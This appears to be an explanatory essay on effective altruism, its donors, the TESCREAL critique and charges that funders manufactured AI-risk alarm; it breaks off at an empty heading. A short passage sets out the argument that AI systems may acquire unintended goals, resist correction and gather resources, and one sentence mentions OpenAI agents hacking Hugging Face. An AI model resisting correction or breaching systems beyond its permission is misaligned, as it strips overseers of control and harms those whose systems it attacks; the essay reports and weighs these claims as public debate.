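# Effective altruism, Silicon Valley and the credibility of AI risk claims

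## The movement, its money and the claims in dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival, and its donors pay for much of the research on that danger. Critics on the left and on the right argue that this fear comes less from evidence than from the beliefs, money and social life of those who voice it. Those who share the fear reply that claims about AI should be judged by facts about the technology. The dispute predates 2026 but intensified that year, when the Trump administration began attacking EA by name.

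### How effective altruists came to AI

The moral idea behind EA goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also accept sacrifices to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in The Standard describes how organisations formed around the idea. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, at first to fight global poverty.

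Members choose causes by asking whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable, a shorthand given in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026). AI risk scores high on importance even for someone who thinks disaster unlikely. About eight billion people are alive, so multiplying that number by a one-in-100,000 reduction in the chance of their all dying gives 80,000 lives saved in expectation. AI risk also scored high on neglect, because for years hardly anyone worked on it. The case is weakest on tractability, because although researchers can count deaths in a trial of bednets, nobody can measure whether a grant changed the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or at all.

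Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. On this view, extinction would be much worse still, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed. Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP that longtermism "came to play a very central role" in EA as MacAskill and others turned to the future of humanity. The worry about AI does not depend on longtermism, since the sum above includes only people now alive.

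The rationalist community is closely related to EA and took up AI earlier. It is based online and in the Bay Area, and centres on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, far abler than any person, could wipe out humanity. According to The Standard, the two movements share many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities. Effective altruists adopted much of the rationalists' alarm about AI, which predates EA's money, and then paid for research on the risk.

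The AI safety community, which works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, has since outgrown both. Olvera reports that it now has its own training programmes and that many recruits with no interest in EA join because they care about AI.

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, write that many adherents of EA gravitated to the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing in both the promise and the danger of AI. The ties are closest at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that he is not part of the movement. But together, The Standard and Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) report that Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate, later married his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company.

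Grants have also linked EA to AI laboratories. In 2019 the foundation now called Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS alumni make up "a meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. Such connections show some overlap between EA and the laboratories, but not what share of any laboratory's staff belongs to EA.

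### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. When the name changed, Coefficient Giving told readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that its relationship with EA would stay the same and that it would keep funding groups that help the movement grow. It has funded AI safety work since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

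Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to give more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had said that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, though he hoped it would. Berger's letter also gives lower figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, which cover only the technical safety team's grants.

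The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Other recent awards matter more to a dispute about credibility, because they show that the foundation supports people who measure AI and investigate its failures as well as people who warn about it. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, is to receive $68 million over three years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

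Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives on a smaller scale. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reports $51 million of grants in 2024 across all causes. He also recalls that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, and that he found his collaborators there.

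For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million that a panel of evaluators recommended he give. Almost $10 million of that is in pledges that he pays only if other donors contribute. A breakdown on the EA Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), assigns about $29 million of the total to AI. The recipients hold a range of views and include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded ($1.6 million); a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation ($1.0 million); the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank ($777,000); and a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University ($170,000).

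Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was an early investor in Anthropic, said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. His philanthropic FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. The Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June, and Fortune (2022) put the total at $160 million on 1 September. Both figures cover all the fund's causes, including a $10 million grant to a vaccine startup, so the amount for AI was smaller.

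FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and wrote that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

It is hard to say exactly how much the field depends on one donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, somewhat more than the foundation's own figure, and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. By these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the money. Its share would fall below 60% in 2026, partly because the *Bulletin* expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large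 stake in OpenAI. These shares are rough because the table may count some money twice.

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. The available figures support his claim for the recent past. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. But one funder is now on course to spend over $1 billion on AI in a single year, so the claim may no longer be true.

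### Who the members are, and what they expect

Nolan and Forlini cite the latest survey of the movement, from 2024, to report that 70% of members lean left, 68.8% are male and 75% are white, with an average age of 32.4. Only 7.3% called themselves libertarian, which is at odds with one common picture of Silicon Valley. About 2,000 people answered, but nobody can check how well they represent the movement because there is no full list of effective altruists. Less committed members were probably less likely to answer.

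These figures do not show how many members expect a catastrophe. Olvera says that people who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% are a loud minority, even within AI safety. Most of the people she knows in the field work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. When asked about "doom", they talk about power grids or bioweapons. She points out that MacAskill himself was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that sets out the minority's view.

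Olvera is defending a movement she belongs to, and she offers impressions where a count would be better. Still, her account is plausible by the movement's own reasoning. A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can spend a whole career trying to prevent it, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. After many conversations, Olvera also thinks that more of the alarmed wing see a real but smaller chance of extinction and "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, their public statements do not reliably reflect what they believe.

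### Three claims and one argument

People who argue about AI risk often disagree about different claims. The *risk claim* is about what AI may do. One version is that advanced systems could escape human control. The *priority claim* is that this danger matters more than other harms that compete for money and attention, such as malaria and discrimination by AI systems already in use. The *policy claim* is about what governments should do in response, such as audit the largest developers or slow them down.

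People can accept one of these claims and reject another. A donor may believe that AI could kill everyone and still put malaria first, because bednets have a track record that AI safety grants lack. A defence official may rank the danger of AI above all others but oppose any slowdown because they expect China to carry on. A trade unionist may want strict rules for AI companies but think talk of extinction is nonsense.

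Both sides conflate the claims. Khaleej Times reports that a White House memo accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families". That is a complaint about how the movement ranks causes, and even if the ranking is bad, it doesn't affect how AI systems behave. Defenders make a similar mistake when they present evidence of danger as though it also settled which law to pass.

In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving says it is plausible that rapid progress could lead to extreme risks, including "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The reasoning behind such statements usually has five premises.

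(1) Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most of the work that confers power, such as research, engineering, persuasion and planning. (2) Competition will push companies and states to let these systems act with little supervision. (3) Developers cannot reliably control which goals a system acquires in training, so some systems will pursue goals nobody intended. (4) Such a system will tend to resist correction and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any goal. (5) People will fail to notice or stop this in time. (6) Therefore advanced AI may permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone.

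Most of the disagreement is about how likely the conclusion is, which the word "may" leaves open. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Two people can therefore accept the same argument in outline while only one of them is badly frightened. This combined probability also leaves out other ways AI could lead to disaster. For example, a person could use an obedient system to design a pathogen even if premises 3 and 4 were false.

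Numbering the premises makes it easier to see which one an objection disputes. A critic who thinks that progress in AI will stall denies premise 1, and one who expects engineers to find and fix faults as they appear denies premise 3 or premise 5. The claim that the believers share houses in Berkeley and draw their salaries from Moskovitz's fortune may well be accurate, and it may explain why so many of them agree, but it doesn't contradict any of the five premises.

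### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Suppose a surveyor tells a householder that the wiring in the house is dangerous, and the householder learns that the surveyor earns a commission on rewiring. The commission may fully explain the warning, but it does not affect whether the wiring is safe, which an electrician can find out by opening the wall. Likewise, the truth of premise 3 depends on how training works, whether the people who believe it got it from an experiment, a donor or a novel. A householder who cannot open the wall, however, still has good reason to take the commission into account.

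## The charge that AI fear is a Silicon Valley ideology

Companies are spending billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024) that profit alone does not explain why anyone set that goal. They trace both the desire to build AGI and the fear of it to seven overlapping ideologies.

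Torres and Gebru both know the people they criticise. Torres spent years among longtermists before turning against them. Gebru, who studies bias in AI systems, says she lost her job at Google for raising concerns about language models. She later founded the research institute DAIR.

### Seven ideologies and one circle of people

TESCREAL is an acronym for the ideologies, in rough order of appearance. The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section.

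| Ideology | When it took shape | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word in 1957, movement in the late 1980s | Technology should turn humans into smarter, longer-lived "posthumans" |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon outrun human understanding |
| Cosmism (modern form) | 2010 | Uploaded minds and sentient machines will spread through space and re-engineer it |
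| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI |
| Effective altruism | 2011, with the Centre for Effective Altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now |

The case for treating these movements as one bundle rests largely on people who belong to several of them. The best example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and later helped to found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

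Money connects them too. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies.

Jaiswal (2025) writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Anyone can check this sort of evidence, and the main connections are on record, though a few connections are weak. For example, Globaia's guide lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

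The definition of a member is also very loose. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList". Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so an effective altruist who accepts longtermism qualifies, even if they find immortality and space colonies absurd.

### The descent from eugenics

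Eugenics is the project of improving humanity's inherited traits. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Several American states pursued this aim through forced sterilisation. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people before it repealed its law in 1979.

Gebru and Torres connect this history to AGI through the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and he called this belief transhumanism. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation, without selective breeding. Gebru and Torres describe the movement that followed as a second wave of eugenics that included the Extropians and their successors.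 In 2007 Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI, and he hoped to build "transhuman AGI". Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest attempt to create a superior being.

The claim about Huxley is accurate. An account from the University of Fribourg also describes him as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism. Gebru and Torres can also show that some of the old attitudes survived. Torres uncovered a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list and later apologised for. Bostrom's list of risks to humanity's future also includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ of 100.

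The paper's claim of a common genealogy is weakest for effective altruism. That movement grew from Peter Singer's argument about distant strangers and worked first on global poverty, and neither came from Huxley. In Truthdig's public discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres points out that Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies. That view, which many people find repugnant, does suggest a shared attitude to disability, but a shared attitude is weaker evidence of a common genealogy than a line of influence would be.

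Even a complete account of where these ideas came from would explain only part of the fear of AI. People who inherit the dream of a superior being have a reason to build one, but it is much less obvious why they would expect it to kill them. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good also voiced worries about machines escaping human control before the Extropians organised.

### Paradise and doom as one project

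The paper concludes that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she thinks each alarm about AGI has led to another company trying to build it. In her account, wealthy believers funded DeepMind to build AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI to build AGI properly. Some of OpenAI's staff later decided that it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic.

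Gebru sometimes exaggerates the pattern, though her main point still holds. She said that Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training and announced xAI the next day, but Globaia's timeline puts the founding three months later.

Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of extinction protects companies from scrutiny. As Jaiswal explains, a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products. Gebru and Torres are concerned with current harms. Workers in Kenya, for example, earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter them out. Gebru says that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own.

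The charge is mostly about priorities and consequences. If warnings about extinction helped start two of the leading AGI companies, the people who issue such warnings ought to be troubled. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. The charge also fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants to halt AI research indefinitely and would permit military strikes on data centres that break the ban, which seems unlikely to help anyone build AGI soon.

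Torres replies that Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future and only wants to reach it safely. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres explains the reasoning behind the strikes: a nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild and one day colonise space, while a hostile AGI would leave nobody. This may well explain why Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war, but not why he thinks AGI would kill everyone.

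Part of the paper does concern the technology. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design such a test for a system meant to do everything. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more", then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. This argument doesn't depend on the paper's account of Galton and eugenics. It also partly supports the people Gebru and Torres oppose, since much of the AI safety community's worry is that developers can't verify how a general system will behave.

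### Effective altruism as a cult

Torres has since taken the argument further in *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why* (December 2025). Torres (2026) repeated the cult charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, when Anthropic seemed close to selling shares to the public. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

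Much of the 2026 essay is about hypocrisy. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried's plan to get rich and give the money to charity. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of spreading a false picture of Bankman-Fried as a man of simple tastes, when he flew on private jets, lived in a $35 million penthouse and owned $300 million of property in the Bahamas. MacAskill told television viewers that he gave away half his income, but a source at a publicity firm told Torres that MacAskill had up to $10 million to promote his book. The Centre for Effective Altruism's umbrella organisation bought a manor house near Oxford for $18.5 million, and Torres says most members learned of the purchase only from a tweet by Torres.

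The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* uses the word "cult" on the basis of similar evidence. It also cites group houses, a 2023 *Time* report of sexual harassment and abuse, and the popularity of polyamory. It criticizes the movement using the movement's own arithmetic, saying that the price of the manor could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention.

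The purchases, the fraud and the harassment reports are matters of fact. "Cult" is a loose interpretation of them, since many churches, universities and political parties also own grand houses and have leaders who don't live up to what they preach. The evidence gives good reason to distrust what the movement's leaders say about their own modesty, but less reason to distrust what they say about AI, because lies about a penthouse have different causes from mistakes about machine learning.

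Features that stop members from changing their minds would matter more. In an earlier Truthdig article, Torres mentions one such feature, Cremer's scoring system, which reportedly gave people extra points for working on problems such as AGI safety and deducted points for working on poverty or climate change. If career rewards followed those scores, agreement inside the movement would be weaker evidence than it looks. Torres also has a stake in the dispute, asking in the 2026 essay for 97 more paid subscribers to cover the year's bills. Given the newsletter's title, Torres has little to gain from finding that effective altruism is fine.

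### A new religion, or a self-portrait

Torres often describes the bundle as a secular religion. On this reading, its founders were atheists who missed the hope that Christianity had offered and recreated it with technology. A future that people engineer for themselves replaces heaven, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, replaces resurrection. AGI becomes God if it goes well and a demon if it does not, and Musk has warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

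The religion scholar Robert Geraci had made a more careful comparison in his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil followed the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people feel estranged from the world as it is, expect a new and perfect one, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on Geraci and adds that in many AI stories, as in the religious texts, upheaval must come before paradise.

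Geraci's comparison of texts is sound, but his subjects were optimists. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the transformation, much as early Christians looked forward to the kingdom of God. The fear of extinction fits the pattern less well, because in Yudkowsky's forecast nobody is saved and no new world follows. Geraci's work is therefore better at explaining why some people expect superintelligence than why some people dread it. The resemblance also does not settle whether either group is right, since forecasts of nuclear war sound like the Book of Revelation too, even though nuclear weapons are real.

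Both camps in Silicon Valley also use the religious comparison against each other. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for a violent attack and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Torres would class Andreessen and the people he blamed as followers of the same religion.

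The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a more secular explanation in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He began with Musk's scenario of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggested that technologists find it plausible because their own companies already pursue a single goal, growth, regardless of the harm to everyone else. He argued that when technologists try to imagine a superintelligence, they picture unrestrained capitalism.

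This is a hypothesis about psychology, which a researcher could test by asking whether people from less ruthless industries find the strawberry story harder to believe. Chiang did not test it. His comparison also gives a reason to worry about AI. If companies full of people with consciences can pursue a narrow target to everyone's harm, and governments struggle to stop them, that is a reason to worry about machines that have a narrow target and no conscience. Chiang wanted readers to worry about the companies first.

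Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks a wider set of beliefs in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that tech billionaires hold an ideology of technological salvation, which reduces every problem to a technical one, suits companies that need endless growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death. He also makes scientific arguments, for example that Mars is far too hostile to serve as a refuge and that exponential trends in computing do not continue forever. The point about computing bears directly on whether companies will build AI that outperforms people, but his account of why the ideology appeals to billionaires does not, because their wanting to believe something doesn't make it true or false.

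### Is the bundle a conspiracy theory?

In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They objected that critics who use the acronym treat a varied set of philosophies as one and then blame a cabal of Silicon Valley elites for promoting it. They called this lazy scholarship. Hughes, a long-standing transhumanist, writes from the left and wants socialists to have a futurism of their own, so he had reason to resent being grouped with Thiel. He and Sennesh returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* makes much the same complaint and compares the label to an ethnic stereotype.

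"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term. A conspiracy theorist claims that people are coordinating in secret, whereas Gebru and Torres point to shared offices, conferences and investments that anyone can look up. They also accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that Torres moves too quickly from the fact that two people know each other to the conclusion that they want the same thing.

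Histories of this kind are also easy to produce. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their language about false paradises to theological debates of the early and mid-20th century. Even if that history is accurate, it does not show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, and their history does not show that Yudkowsky is wrong either.

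In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan gives the critics more credit. She thinks the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley don't notice they share: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would similarly notice how much they agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone in the conversation as if they believed all of it.

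Brennan also argues that the dispute with longtermists is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about climate change. According to Brennan, hardly anyone devotes their life to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance. But Gebru recalls that more than ten years before the Truthdig discussion, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of extinction should come first, because so many people might live in the future. Both may be right about different people. If someone reasons as Gebru's acquaintance did, their conclusion depends mostly on longtermist values and hardly at all on the evidence about AI. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% doesn't need those values, because the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to act.

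### The believers who are not afraid

Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. He thinks that AI will cure diseases and take people to the stars, and he considers the chance of doom very low. Other accelerationists, who want AI development to go ahead quickly with little regulation, agree with him. One objection to the charge is therefore that if the same culture produced both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, it cannot explain why Yudkowsky is afraid.

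Gebru and Torres can answer this, because they always said that the two men belonged to the same ideological family. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres said that both schools imagine the same future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Andreessen is therefore good evidence for the claim that this culture made AGI the goal.

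If the two camps share a vision but differ in their estimates of the danger, something other than the vision must explain the difference, such as technical judgement, temperament or money. Silicon Valley's culture might explain why so many insiders accept one premise of the argument for AI risk, that companies will build AI more capable than people. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect this. But of the two, only Yudkowsky thinks that developers will lose control of such AI, and the culture they share can't explain that disagreement.

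The objection does not rule out the culture's influence, however. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. Similarly, if 30% of people in this culture expected AI to cause a catastrophe and only 5% of comparable people outside it did, the culture could be a powerful cause of fear even if thousands of its members agreed with Andreessen. Testing this would require comparing insiders with outsiders who know as much about AI.

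Torres's case suggests that a person can reject the culture and keep much of the fear. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. When Gebru asked Torres why they had left longtermism, Torres cited reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments about future people weak, and learning how utopian movements had turned violent. None of these is a reason to think that AI is safe. But Torres spent many years inside the movement, so the case is imperfect evidence that the fear is independent of the culture.

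Gebru's explanation of converts has a deeper problem. She accepts that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" before he began to warn about extinction. She attributes the change to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and wonders whether scientists are drawn to such beliefs because they want to feel important. That may be true of some. But if fearful insiders confirm the theory, unafraid insiders are treated as holding another form of the same ideology, and outsiders who become afraid are treated as converts, then no pattern of opinion could count against it. Her claim that ideology leads companies to pursue AGI is easier to test. If laboratories whose founders and funders have no ties to any of the seven ideologies pursue AGI just as hard, competition and profit would be enough to explain the race.

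## The charge that donors manufactured the alarm

Gebru and Torres trace the fear of AI to a set of ideas. Other critics argue that a few donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, made that fear prominent in public life by paying for staff in government offices, for journalism, and for dozens of organisations that appear independent. A senator who hears the same warning from an aide, a think tank and a newspaper may believe that three separate sources agree, even though the same donor funds all of them.

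### Fellows in Congress

The charge reached a wide audience in October 2023 through a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in government offices and think tanks. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for advanced AI and had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

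American law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other groups do the same, but critics objected that this funder had a stake in the subject. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation.

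Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and does not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The foundation also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The stated criterion was weaker than a test of belief, but applicants would have learned from it what the funder cared about.

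The senators' offices said that the senators make their own decisions. No doubt they do, but an aide who understands a technical subject better than anyone else in the office influences those decisions. Politico showed that the fellows had access but did not identify a provision that any of them had put into a bill.

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government, to research the risks of advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several policy contacts. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesperson said that Alstott wanted to keep the proposal private because it was unfinished, and that the grants did not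 affect RAND's recommendations.

Alstott may well have favoured licensing before the grant, since funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. The secrecy is more awkward for RAND, because voters could not know who was behind an idea that legislators were hearing.

By 2025 Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone. The Republican senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists support. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

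China hawks want the same chip policy for their own reasons, so Banks hardly needed a fellow to suggest it. The Examiner also reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Open Philanthropy's funding of these fellows is evidence against the charge that it meant to plant believers in Congress.

### Many voices, one source

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has compiled a guide to hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt concludes that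 the field is a "top down" movement with no grassroots. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, likewise argues that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically".

Weiss-Blatt puts the total at more than $1 billion. She explains the figure in a post preserved in the collection *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, but both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding that amount brings the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

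A total of that size is credible, given that Coefficient Giving alone expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. But it includes money for studying the risk as well as publicising it, and a grant for testing models does not pay for alarm in the way that a grant for advertising does. The map shows who funded each group, but not what the group's staff would have said without the money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister" than the map suggests.

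*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) gives a good example of one donor supporting several organizations. Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to the think tank Rethink Priorities to study AI governance. Rethink Priorities then funded a new body, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which coordinated with the Center for a New American Security, another recipient of Open Philanthropy's money. A congressional aide who met all three could easily have assumed their views were independent.

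Matsakis also describes two groups that do not fit this account. Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely by himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose polls many news outlets picked up, began with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The two groups are connected to the others through their founders, who had both organised effective altruist student groups years earlier. In their case, the shared belief came before any grant from Moskovitz.

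Weiss-Blatt's own research supports the same conclusion. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she quotes old forum posts to argue that the movement's leaders used global poverty to attract recruits, hoping to interest them in AI. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, work on that risk dwarfs poverty relief. In 2013 Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot". The posts are embarrassing, but GiveWell sends hundreds of millions of dollars to health charities each year, which is hard to dismiss as a recruiting tactic.

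By Weiss-Blatt's account, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016, when people who feared AI had already been recruiting for years. That timing makes it harder to argue that donors created the alarm. The donors made a small group of believers much larger and better organised, which greatly affects how many warnings a legislator hears, but they did not invent the group's beliefs.

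### Reporters and influencers

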